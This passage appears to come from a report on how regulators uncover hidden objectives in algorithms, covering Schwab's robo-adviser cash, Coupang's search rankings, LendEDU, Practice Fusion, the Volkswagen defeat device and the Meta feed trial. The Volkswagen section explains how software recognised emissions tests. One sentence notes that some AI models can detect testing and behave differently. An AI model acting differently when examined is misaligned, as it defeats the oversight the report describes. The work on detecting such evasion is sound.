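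Black-box testing would not have exposed this. The cash holding was not secret, and a tester who opened a hundred accounts could have recorded the percentage in each. But financial advisers disagree about how much cash is sensible, so nobody could have judged 12% wrong from the figure alone. A pattern across accounts would also have been ambiguous. Giving cautious clients more cash would be consistent with both a careful investment method and a revenue target that Schwab had spread plausibly across its portfolios. Schwab had made a claim about its process in the disclosures, so the SEC needed evidence of how Schwab had actually chosen the percentages.

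Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the clients they had harmed. About $52 million of this was disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) plus interest, and $135 million was a civil penalty. They also accepted a censure and hired an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing.

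The SEC relied on the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, not the FTC Act. According to a short SEC summary of the proceeding, the two advisory subsidiaries violated section 206(2), which bans practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on clients; section 206(4); and a rule requiring advisers to adopt adequate compliance policies. The brokerage subsidiary violated section 206(4), the compliance rule and a rule against misleading advertisements. The summary does not list section 206(1), which requires proof of intent to defraud. Negligence is enough under section 206(2), so the SEC could use the internal analyses without proving that anyone at Schwab had set out to cheat clients.

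Investment advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. Schwab's silence about the cost of the cash was therefore easier to challenge than similar silence from a hotel-comparison site, which has no such duty.

Schwab defended the product after the settlement in a statement reproduced in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. The company said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding part of their money in cash, and that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue". This defense has some merit, because clients could see the cash in their accounts and could guess that a free service made money somehow. But Schwab had advertised "no hidden fees", and clients who knew that a bank profits from deposits would not necessarily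 know that this profit determined how much of their money it would hold. The disclosure text that Charles Schwab attached to a press statement now says that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", whereas the SEC said "most market conditions".

Six days before the SEC announced its order, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over the same cash holdings. The plaintiffs alleged that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of its clients' money in cash, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. The SEC's case was about what Schwab had told clients about the cash, so no one had to decide how much cash would have been right.

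### How Coupang ranked its own products

Coupang is the largest online retailer in South Korea. It sells its own goods and runs a marketplace for about 210,000 outside vendors, who compete with it for places in the same search results. Jeong and Ahn (2024) report in *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation* that the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the national competition regulator, pointed to this dual role as a source of conflicts of interest.

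Coupang sorted search results by default in an order it called "Coupang Ranking", and told shoppers that this order reflected objective criteria such as sales and user preference. The KFTC announced in June 2024 that Coupang had been raising its own products in the ranking since February 2019. It counted at least 64,250 of these products, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products*. Of these, 58,658 were goods that Coupang bought from suppliers and resold, and 5,592 were products sold under its own labels.

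Coupang used three programs to do this, which Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission's Correction Order for Coupang 'Countdown'* describes:

- Product Promotion fixed selected products in the first three places.
- Strategic Good Product multiplied the basic ranking score by 1.5 for private-brand products and for fashion items that Coupang had bought for resale.
- Cold Start Framework fixed products that Coupang had bought for resale at set places in the results. Engineers use "cold start" for the difficulty of ranking something new that has no sales history.

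Suppose two outside brands of bottled water score 90 and 84, and Coupang's brand scores 62. Multiplying 62 by 1.5 gives 93, which moves Coupang's water from third place to first. The outside sellers can't see the multiplier, so they may conclude that shoppers prefer Coupang's brand. Fixing a product's rank has an even larger effect, since it works with any score. Some private-brand products went from outside the top 100 to first place, according to *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands* (Kwon, Seok and Yeom, 2024).

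Coupang said its private brands ranked highly because consumers liked them. That would have been difficult to refute from search results alone, since a popular product and a promoted one look the same on the page. The records of the three programs make this explanation much less convincing, because a product that shoppers already preferred would not have needed a fixed place at the top.

### The internal records

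The KFTC also had internal documents about the purpose of the programs. Coupang had made higher profitability a company-wide goal around 2019. In one document, staff reported that they had successfully launched an algorithm that raised products in the search results, in line with business strategy, "to improve gross profit". Shoppers who read the public description of Coupang Ranking would not have expected gross profit to be among its criteria.

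Coupang also ran an internal experiment in the second quarter of 2019, which found that Product Promotion increased total sales of the selected products by 76%. Yonhap's *Coupang fined $102 mil. for alleged manipulation of search algorithm, product reviews* presented this as the increase for all the favoured products over the whole period, but the figure came from one program in one quarter.

The 76% figure is good evidence that a place in the top three affects what people buy, but weaker evidence that they were misled. Shoppers in a hurry might buy the first bottle of water they see, whatever they believe about the ranking. The KFTC also needed Coupang's public description of the ranking to connect the sales to a false belief.

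### Reviews by employees

The KFTC's second complaint was about product reviews. From February 2019, Coupang had 2,297 employees write 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 private-brand products, with an average rating of 4.8 stars. That is about ten reviews for each product, enough to make a new item look established. The reviews also affected the search ranking, which depended partly on the number of reviews and the average rating.

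Coupang did not tell shoppers that employees had written these reviews until the KFTC inspected its offices in June 2021. It then placed the notices at the bottom of the page or several clicks away. The company called the reviews a legal form of marketing that gave customers information. Its own rules for outside sellers weakened that argument, because they barred sellers from reviewing their own goods and described the practice as a "serious illegal act" that harmed competition.

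### The fine and the shelf defence

The KFTC applied a provision of Korea's Fair Trade Act that prohibits luring a competitor's customers by deception. The regulator has to show that customers were likely to think a company's goods were significantly better than they are, or significantly better than a rival's, but it does not have to show that anyone actually made that mistake. Although the provision is part of a competition statute, this test is much like the one in misleading-conduct law elsewhere, except that the perceived advantage must be significant.

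The KFTC first announced a fine of 140 billion won, then raised it to 162.8 billion won (about $116 million) in August 2024. It raised the fine because it had added about 11 months of sales, up to June 2024, to the calculation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang*. The KFTC also ordered Coupang to stop both practices and referred the company and CPLB, its private-brand subsidiary, to prosecutors.

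Coupang answered that retailers have always decided how to arrange their shelves. It called its ranking "product placement" in a press release quoted in *Coupang's Rocket Delivery faces antitrust fine*, and said no regulator anywhere had penalized a company for this. It also warned that it might have to stop its popular next-day delivery service if it could not recommend the goods it stocked.

The comparison with supermarket shelves is reasonable up to a point. Supermarkets put their own brands at eye level and charge suppliers for good positions, and few shoppers assume that the best-placed products are the best. But supermarkets don't usually claim to arrange products by popularity. Coupang's description of its ranking was false in the way a supermarket's sign would be if it said the cereals were arranged by popularity when the first three places were reserved for the store's own brand.

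*FTC ruling on Coupang's search manipulation may rock e-commerce* reports the KFTC's view that Coupang could keep promoting its goods with search advertisements, banners and filters, but could not present that promotion as an ordinary search result. "FTC" in the title is a common Korean abbreviation for the KFTC.

### The Naver ruling and the choice of records

The shelf defence became much stronger in October 2025, when South Korea's highest court ruled on a similar case against Naver, the country's leading search company. In January 2021, the KFTC had fined Naver 26.6 billion won for altering the algorithm of its price-comparison service to favour merchants on its own marketplace. The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in full. The Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025) overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

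Naver had adjusted its algorithm dozens of times during the period, and the KFTC built its case on five adjustments that had helped Naver's marketplace. The judges said that search algorithms improve by trial and error and that some bias along the way is unavoidable, so picking out a few changes could give a distorted picture of what the company intended. They also considered it normal for a business to study how each change affected the results, so internal papers about those effects were not in themselves proof of a plan to restrict competition.

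The objection is statistically sound. If a company makes 40 changes for reasons unrelated to its own merchants, about 20 will help those merchants a little by chance. A regulator that presents only the five most helpful changes can make neutral engineering look like a scheme. It would do better to produce the full log, count the changes that helped and hurt those merchants, and compare the reasons engineers gave for them.

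The court made this criticism when it considered whether Naver intended to restrict competition, which the KFTC had to prove for its charge of abusing a dominant position. On the separate charge of deceiving customers, the judges held that a company may design a ranking around its own business strategy and need not announce that strategy. A ranking becomes unlawful if it deceives people in a way that could impair their choices. Naver had told shoppers that it sorted products by indices of relevance, popularity and trust, and it offered other orders, such as lowest price. The court thought ordinary shoppers would have understood from this that the ranking did not simply compare the products' merits. The law firm Kim & Chang, which represented Naver, called the ruling a landmark for platforms that favour their own services.

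A court took a similar approach in another case, about the extra weight Naver gave certain videos in its search results. Digital Today reported that the court found no proof that viewers considered the higher-ranked videos significantly better.

Like Naver, Coupang described its criteria and let shoppers choose a different order. The legal scholar So Jung Kim argues that the KFTC's decision against Coupang fits badly with the Supreme Court's reasoning, partly because the regulator inferred a significant effect from higher rankings and sales without properly analysing differences in quality or what consumers believed. Kim would prefer rules that encourage platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings.

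Some of the three programs are easier to defend than others, however. The 1.5 multiplier is close to what Naver did, since an ordinary score still determined most of the outcome and the company adjusted it for business reasons. A fixed place is harder to defend because the stated criteria have no influence on which product appears there. Product Promotion probably gives the Korean courts their best reason to distinguish Coupang from Naver.

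### Coupang's challenge and the trade dispute

Coupang asked the Seoul High Court to cancel the KFTC's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The court suspended the order requiring Coupang to change its practices but not the fine, which Coupang paid and can recover if it wins, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*. Prosecutors indicted Coupang and CPLB over the rankings on 1 May 2025, according to the same newspaper's *Prosecution Indicts Coupang for Manipulating PB Product Search Rankings*.

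At a hearing in June 2026, Coupang and the KFTC disagreed about what the Naver ruling meant for Coupang. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, described the central issue as whether a shopping site's ranking should reflect its business judgment or the objective quality of the goods. The lawsuit was still under way on 28 August, according to Financial News' *Coupang, Already Under Repeated KFTC Scrutiny, Faces Court Battle Over '7-Day Notice'* (2026). Korean courts had overturned an earlier KFTC fine over Coupang's treatment of suppliers because the evidence was too weak, according to the same article.

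The decision has also become part of a trade dispute. Coupang is listed in New York, and in January 2026 two of its American investors, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked the US Trade Representative to investigate how Korea treats the company. Their exhibits included the article by Kwon and colleagues on the ranking fine, but much of the complaint concerned Korea's response to a large leak of customer data. On 1 July, the House Judiciary Committee published a 35-page report accusing Korea of breaching a trade deal through "discriminatory attacks" on Coupang and other American companies, according to Yonhap's *US House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang* (2026). Kim's *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang* (2026) reports the Korean foreign ministry's reply that the committee had presented only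 Coupang's side. Lee's *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (2026) reports that by late September the dispute was complicating talks over $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States.

The charge of discrimination looks weak for the ranking decision itself, because the KFTC had already used the same provision against Naver, a Korean company, for similar conduct. Coupang's fine was about six times as large as Naver's, but the KFTC also accused Coupang of fixing products' places in the rankings and arranging reviews.

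### LendEDU's paid positions

A company that sells influence over its recommendations has to agree on terms with the buyer, which produces evidence that an internal decision might not. LendEDU ran an American website comparing student loans, personal loans and credit cards, and described its information as objective and unbiased. In a complaint announced in February 2020, the FTC alleged that lenders could pay for higher positions and better ratings. Andrew Smith, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said the site had sold its rankings to the highest bidder.

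The FTC also alleged that most of the favourable reviews of LendEDU on an outside review site came from its employees or their friends, relatives and associates. The company and its operators agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how they ranked products. The order became final in May 2020.

LendEDU had promised that its rankings were independent of payment, so the FTC only had to prove that LendEDU sold them. It did not have to show which student loan was best for anyone, or that the lender that paid the most offered a bad one. The case was also much simpler than Trivago, because the FTC did not need experts to estimate how much weight a complicated formula gave to payments.

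### Practice Fusion's alerts to doctors

Practice Fusion sold software that American doctors used to keep patient records. Its clinical decision support alerts recommended tests or treatments while a doctor was treating a patient. A doctor would expect such an alert to follow medical evidence. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion had taken payments from drug companies that wanted the alerts to increase their sales.

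In the most serious arrangement, a manufacturer later identified as Purdue Pharma paid nearly $1 million for an alert about treating pain that was intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. According to the department, Practice Fusion let sponsors help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and, in some cases, draft its wording. In its sales pitches, Practice Fusion emphasized how much money the extra prescriptions would bring in.

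Those pitches were valuable evidence of why the alert existed, because they promised a drug company more revenue. The number of prescriptions would not have shown the alert's purpose, since doctors prescribe painkillers for many reasons and an alert about pain can be good medicine.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, about $26 million to resolve the criminal case and the rest to resolve civil claims. The government relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute and the False Claims Act rather than misleading-conduct law. The criminal charges were under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which prohibits payments meant to influence purchases that federal health programs fund. The civil claims were under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false demands for government money. Under that act, a claim to Medicare for a drug is false if it resulted from a kickback. The government also alleged that Practice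 Fusion had obtained official certification for its software by deceit.

Prosecutors therefore had to trace the payment and its purpose, without having to prove what doctors believed about the alerts or that the belief affected what they prescribed. A consumer regulator investigating a sponsored shopping recommendation would have the same kind of contract as evidence, but it could not use these laws because no federal health spending would be involved. It would have to establish what users understood.

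### What a settled finding is worth

A regulator and a company often settle to avoid a trial. The regulator saves years of work and the risk of losing. The company learns exactly what it has to pay, keeps its engineers out of the witness box and avoids a judgment that its customers could use in their own lawsuits. The two sides agree on a result without a judge having heard the company's witnesses or read the internal documents in context.

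| Case | Where the account of the facts comes from | Did the company accept it? | Has a court tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab | An SEC order that the company agreed to | It neither admitted nor denied it | No |
| LendEDU | An FTC complaint | No | No |
| Practice Fusion | A criminal settlement and a civil one | Yes in the criminal case, no in the civil case | No trial took place |
| Coupang | A KFTC decision | No | Its challenge was pending in August 2026 |
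| Naver's price-comparison service | A KFTC decision | No | Yes: the High Court upheld it, then the Supreme Court overturned that judgment |

Practice Fusion's criminal settlement is the most reliable of the three. It was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges as long as the company keeps certain promises. Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and taken money from Purdue, the opioid maker. Purdue then pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that included these payments, so both companies have admitted to them.

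Schwab made no such admission. Its failure to dispute the SEC's account is weak evidence either way, because the SEC's rules at the time barred settling companies from publicly denying its allegations. The order is still more than an accusation, because the SEC had Schwab's internal analyses and is unlikely to have misreported a figure such as the 29.4% cash holding, which Schwab could easily have corrected. The SEC's conclusion about why Schwab chose those figures is more open to question. An investment team might have believed that holding cash was a sound investment decision and also welcomed the revenue, and a trial would have given Schwab's staff a chance to say so.

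A settlement also does not establish what the law requires. No court has decided whether Schwab's disclosures were misleading, and the next robo-adviser to face similar charges can argue that they were not. Naver, by contrast, contested the KFTC's decision against it, and the Supreme Court rejected central parts of the KFTC's reasoning on largely the same evidence. Until then, the decision had stood for nearly five years as the leading Korean precedent on rankings that favour the platform's owner, with the support of an appeal court.

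### When nobody wrote the objective down

Internal documents can prove an objective only if somebody recorded it and the record survived. Staff who expect an investigation may discuss sensitive changes by phone, and companies routinely delete old messages. Other staff may exaggerate, for example when a product manager claims credit for a rise in profit that had another cause. A single memo can reflect one team's opinion rather than the company's eventual decision.

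The gap is larger when the objective came from training. Schwab's staff had to choose a percentage and Coupang's engineers had to write the number 1.5 into a program, but the change log of a trained model may contain only an entry such as "retrained on last month's clicks". Developers sometimes investigate how a trained system behaves, as social media companies did when they studied the effects of their feeds. A regulator can demand the results of such an investigation, but only if the developers carried one out.

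## Testing from outside: software that behaved differently when examined

An investigator who can't see a company's code or emails can still test its product. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. Their software detected the official emissions test, kept the exhaust clean during the test and cut back the pollution controls the rest of the time.

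### How the engine recognized a test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets limits on several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. A laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile imitates city traffic, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

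Regulators publish the conditions of an emissions test so that any laboratory can repeat it fairly, as Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, a study of the engine software. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a car under test will do. Every car that follows the prescribed speed profile will have covered nearly the same distance after 300 seconds, while a car in real traffic soon departs from it. The engine's computer already tracks time and speed, so it can make the comparison without extra equipment. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also listed air pressure and steering wheel position among the software's inputs. Steering wheel position reveals a test because nobody steers a car while it runs on rollers.

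When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. Otherwise it made them much less effective, because running them in full had drawbacks that drivers would notice. Some of the cars had a lean NOx trap, which stores nitrogen oxides and fills up in 30 to 300 seconds. To empty it, the engine burns a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses more fuel and makes more soot. Other models inject a urea solution into the exhaust. By injecting less of it, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, could fit a smaller tank, keep more trunk space and let owners drive further between services.

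In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test, and they added the steering-wheel check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen later installed the new software in cars already on the road and told their owners that the update was an improvement. These details come from the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

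### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned the West Virginia study for about $69,000. European researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe exceeded their NOx limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. The council hoped cars built for America's stricter limits would show European lawmakers that clean diesels were feasible, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a later presentation by the study's engineers (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

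Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, called the cars A, B and C. They were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team rented two of them and borrowed the Passat from a private owner. Each carried a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust as the car moves, over five routes:

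- a highway between Ontario, California, and downtown Los Angeles;
- city streets in Los Angeles;
- a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres;
- city streets in San Diego;
- city streets in San Francisco.

The legal limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx control | Lean NOx trap | Urea injection | Urea injection |
| Laboratory result, grams per km | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
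| Result on the five routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

The team had already checked for several innocent explanations. A scan found no fault codes in any of the cars. The engines were warm at the start of each drive, which should have lowered the readings. The engineers checked the portable equipment against California's laboratory instruments while the Passat ran on the rollers. The Los Angeles city route closely followed the streets on which the original federal test was based, so the laboratory profile was reasonably similar to at least one of the drives.

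The Jetta's emissions rose when its soot filter was cleaning itself, but this could not explain why they exceeded the limit. On the highway route, the car emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre without the cleaning and 0.81 with it, and even the lower figure was more than nine times the limit.

The Passat's results were more ambiguous. The team also drove it from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. It averaged about six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Someone with only these readings might have blamed hills and traffic. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions, and they accused no one of cheating.

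### How regulators ruled out other explanations

High emissions on the road did not alone prove a violation. American emissions limits applied to laboratory tests, and at the time passenger cars did not also have to pass a road test. The law prohibited "defeat devices", design features that make emissions controls less effective in normal driving. It made exceptions for features that the official test substantially covered, that protected the car from damage or accidents, or that were needed to start the engine. Regulators therefore had to find out why the Volkswagens' emissions were higher on the road.

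The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, took the lead and worked with the EPA. It asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. Volkswagen employees had learned of the study's results in March 2014, and their supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October they blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company announced a voluntary recall.

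The board's spokesman, Stanley Young, told ABC News that Volkswagen offered one explanation after another and that the agency's technicians kept getting the same result when they tried to fix the problem in the laboratory. The technicians also devised a special test. eWeek's *Volkswagen Emission Test Scheme Probably Not Industry's Only Case* reports that during this test the car reduced NOx only partially at first, then injected too little urea and eventually none. A worn catalyst would not explain the drop in urea, because the car's computer controls how much is injected.

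The regulators also threatened to withhold approval of Volkswagen's 2016 models, which the company could not sell without it. Most consumer agencies lack that power. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the California board that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA publicly accused it on 18 September.

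The board had been less successful with the larger 3-litre engines. In March 2015, Audi employees said these engines did not have the problem, and California approved the new models the next day. Audi admitted in November that the engines also contained a defeat device. By then the board had told manufacturers to expect new test procedures, in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*.

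### From an emissions breach to a misleading-conduct case

The FTC polices advertising but does not enforce emissions limits. In March 2016, it sued Volkswagen's American subsidiary over a seven-year campaign for "clean diesel" cars, which included Super Bowl commercials. The FTC said the company had falsely claimed that the cars had low emissions, were environmentally friendly, met emissions standards and would hold their resale value. Volkswagen had sold or leased more than 550,000 of them, at an average price of about $28,000.

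Road measurements could show that the claim about low emissions was false. The claim about meeting the standards was harder to disprove from measurements alone, because the cars passed the laboratory test. That claim was false because Volkswagen had obtained its certificates by hiding the defeat device, as the company had admitted by 2016.

Volkswagen settled with the FTC, the EPA and California over the 2-litre cars, and agreed to offer buybacks or early lease terminations for nearly 500,000 of them. A second FTC settlement followed, and in all Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche repaid consumers more than $9.5 billion, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report* (2020), with payments for more than 88% of the vehicles. Owners could return the car or have it modified, and the FTC reported that more than 86% of those who completed a claim returned it. That suggests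 many of them cared about the deception, but the buyback came with compensation, so the return rate is imperfect evidence of materiality.

In Australia, the case against Volkswagen mainly concerned false statements it had made to the government. The company admitted making false representations about compliance with emissions standards when it sought to import more than 57,000 diesel vehicles between 2011 and 2015, and again when it listed them, according to Peters & Peters' *Australian Federal Court refuses to grant VW leave to appeal record fine*. The ACCC and Volkswagen jointly proposed a penalty of A$75 million. Justice Lindsay Foster called the deal "outrageous" and the agreed account of the harm "a bunch of weasel words", as The Conversation reported in *High Court decision on $125 million fine for Volkswagen is a warning*. In December 2019, he set the penalty at A$125 million.

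Volkswagen appealed to have the A$75 million restored. In April 2021, the appeal judges held that the A$125 million penalty "was not excessive, let alone manifestly excessive", according to QLS Proctor's *Emissions excessive, but not the $125m penalty* (2021). The High Court then refused to hear a further appeal, according to the ACCC's *High Court denies Volkswagen leave to appeal $125 million penalty*. The penalty was about five times the previous record under the Australian Consumer Law and nearly three times Trivago's later penalty.

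### What outside tests can prove

The road study showed that two cars behaved very differently in two settings, but evidence that anyone had intended this came only later, from documents and admissions. According to the plea agreement, supervisors realized around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new American limits and attracted enough customers. One engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi software they were borrowing was "pure" cycle-beating, the industry's term for evading a test. That November, a supervisor told staff to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

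A difference in behavior between two settings is most incriminating when the settings differ only in whether somebody is checking. Suppose a regulator runs the same 500 searches on the broadband site from its own office and from ordinary homes on the same street. If Plan A tops the list in the homes but almost never in the office, it is hard to think of an innocent reason. If the homes are in another city, the site may be showing the plans available there.

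Three features made the road study persuasive:

- **Realistic conditions.** Ordinary cars drove in ordinary traffic, so Volkswagen could not dismiss the results as artificial.
- **A physical quantity.** A gram of NOx is the same for the tester, the company and the judge.
- **A known limit.** The law had already decided how much was too much, and an excess of 15 times left little room for argument about measurement error.

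### Why rankings and text are harder to test

A test of recommendations can be realistic, but this takes more work because many systems tailor their output to a person's history, which a new test account doesn't have. There is usually no physical quantity to measure, except where the claim concerns something like price, and legal limits are even rarer. No statute specifies how often a fair broadband site should put Plan A first, or how favourably a chatbot may describe a sponsor's product.

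In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) report 323 experiments with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They fed each account partisan videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the other side than Republican accounts did.

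This is good evidence of a difference in treatment. It appeared in all three states and persisted after the researchers accounted for public measures of popularity such as likes, views and shares. Unlike emissions testers, however, they had to use judgment to classify the videos by party, and they had no legal limit to compare with the 11.8%. An equal split is one possible standard, but a feed that predicts what people will watch could depart from it without any political aim, for example if Republican viewers watched partisan videos for longer. The researchers could not see TikTok's own data on watch time or the objective its engineers had set. To bring a misleading-conduct case based on this finding, a regulator would also need to identify something TikTok had led users to believe about political balance.

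Detecting a small difference takes many more tests than detecting a large one. Suppose Plan A comes first in 58 of 100 searches on the broadband site and in 50 of 100 on a rival site. The standard error of that eight-point gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about seven points, so the gap is weak evidence that the sites differ. With 1,000 searches on each site, the standard error falls to about two points and the same gap becomes strong evidence of a difference, though it doesn't show the cause.

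Outside testers can change only the inputs that users control, such as postcode or download speed. They can't set the commission to zero, as an expert with access to the formula could. But if a provider announces that it has halved its commissions, and its plans drop down the list the next day at unchanged prices, the commission is the most likely cause. A tester would still have to check whether the site had changed its formula for another reason on the same day.

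Finally, a company can recognize its testers if their automated accounts search too quickly, connect from a data centre or never buy anything. Testers can reduce this risk by recruiting ordinary users and varying the questions, just as the West Virginia engineers tested cars on the road instead of on rollers.

Contag and colleagues instead searched the engine software itself. They analysed 926 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. Searching the code works when programmers have written the test-recognition rule as explicit instructions. Some AI models can also detect when somebody is testing them, but if they learned this in training, there may be no such instructions to find.

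## Insiders, test accounts and trials over engagement-driven feeds

In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The state's investigators had used test accounts, as the TikTok researchers did in 2024. But the state also had Meta's internal research, a former engineering director willing to testify, and an expert who could explain to the jury what the ranking algorithm was built to do.

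Nearly every American state has brought similar claims against Meta, and more than half have sued TikTok. The states allege that the companies told parents and teenagers that safety or wellbeing came first while they tuned their feeds to increase the time users spent on them.

### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed picks a few dozen posts from the thousands it could show. The details differ between companies, but a typical engagement-driven feed works like this:

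1. Collect candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers.
2. Predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each post, and how long they will look at it.
3. Multiply each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and add up the results.
4. Show the posts with the highest scores first.
5. Record what the user does, and train the next version of the prediction model on it.

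In this invented example, a like is worth 1 point, a comment 5 points and each second of viewing 0.1 points.

| | A cousin's graduation photo | A stranger's crash-diet video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 4% | 3% |
| Expected viewing time | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Score | 0.80 | 2.20 |

The video wins easily. If the company cut the weight on viewing time to 0.01, the photo would win by 0.53 to 0.40.

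The company chooses the objective when it sets the weights, but nobody there has to decide to promote crash diets. The model learns from past behaviour that this user tends to keep watching videos about them. A feed that optimizes exactly the objective its designers gave it can therefore do things they never asked for.

### What New Mexico alleged

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, Meta had represented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees and outside experts. The state also alleged that recommendation systems steered children's accounts toward sexually explicit material and predatory adults, and that features built for engagement harmed children's mental health.

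The state brought these claims under two prohibitions in its Unfair Practices Act. The first covers false or misleading statements that a business knowingly makes in connection with selling its goods or services. New Mexico's courts treat a statement as knowingly made if the business should have discovered with reasonable diligence that it was misleading. The second covers "unconscionable" practices, which take grossly unfair advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity. A separate public nuisance claim went to the judge alone.

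The knowledge requirement made the case harder to prove than one under section 5 of the FTC Act or section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. It also made Meta's internal documents more valuable.

### The test accounts

Torrez's team posed as children on Meta's platforms, then documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Evidence from test accounts is vivid and hard to explain away. If adults send sexual messages to a profile with a listed age of 13, the platform has exposed a child's account to those adults. The company's response also matters, because it can't claim it didn't know about a message that someone reported to it.

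But a few invented profiles can't show how often real children have the same experience. An investigator who wants to attract predators may build a profile that attracts more of them than a typical child's would. The accounts also couldn't show why the platforms recommended what they did.

### The internal documents and the people who explained them

Judge Bryan Biedscheid set out the evidence in August 2026 in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026). Several documents dealt with what Meta's systems were trying to increase:

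- In a research presentation from June 2023, Meta staff wrote that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".
- A presentation from May 2020 included a graphic with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.
- An internal report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".

In June 2019, Meta tested what Instagram recommended to adults who behaved like groomers (adults who befriend children in order to abuse them). Staff reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

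This last figure gives a rate, which the state's test accounts could not provide. It also shows a learned behaviour that followed from a chosen objective, without anyone at Meta needing to want that outcome. An algorithm that recommends accounts similar to those a person already follows will recommend more children's accounts to someone who follows children, unless its designers prevent it.

Arturo Bejar ran the engineering team responsible for protecting users from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He made the same point in court, testifying that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", and that this was also true when the interest was little girls.

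The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on recommendation algorithms, explained that such systems rank posts according to goals their developers set, and that Meta used engagement-maximizing algorithms for all users, including teenagers. He told the court that Meta could instead have given more weight to safety and wellbeing, asked users more often what they valued, or judged changes over a longer period than the very short experiments he found were common at the company. This testimony presented the objective as Meta's choice, which the state needed to show.

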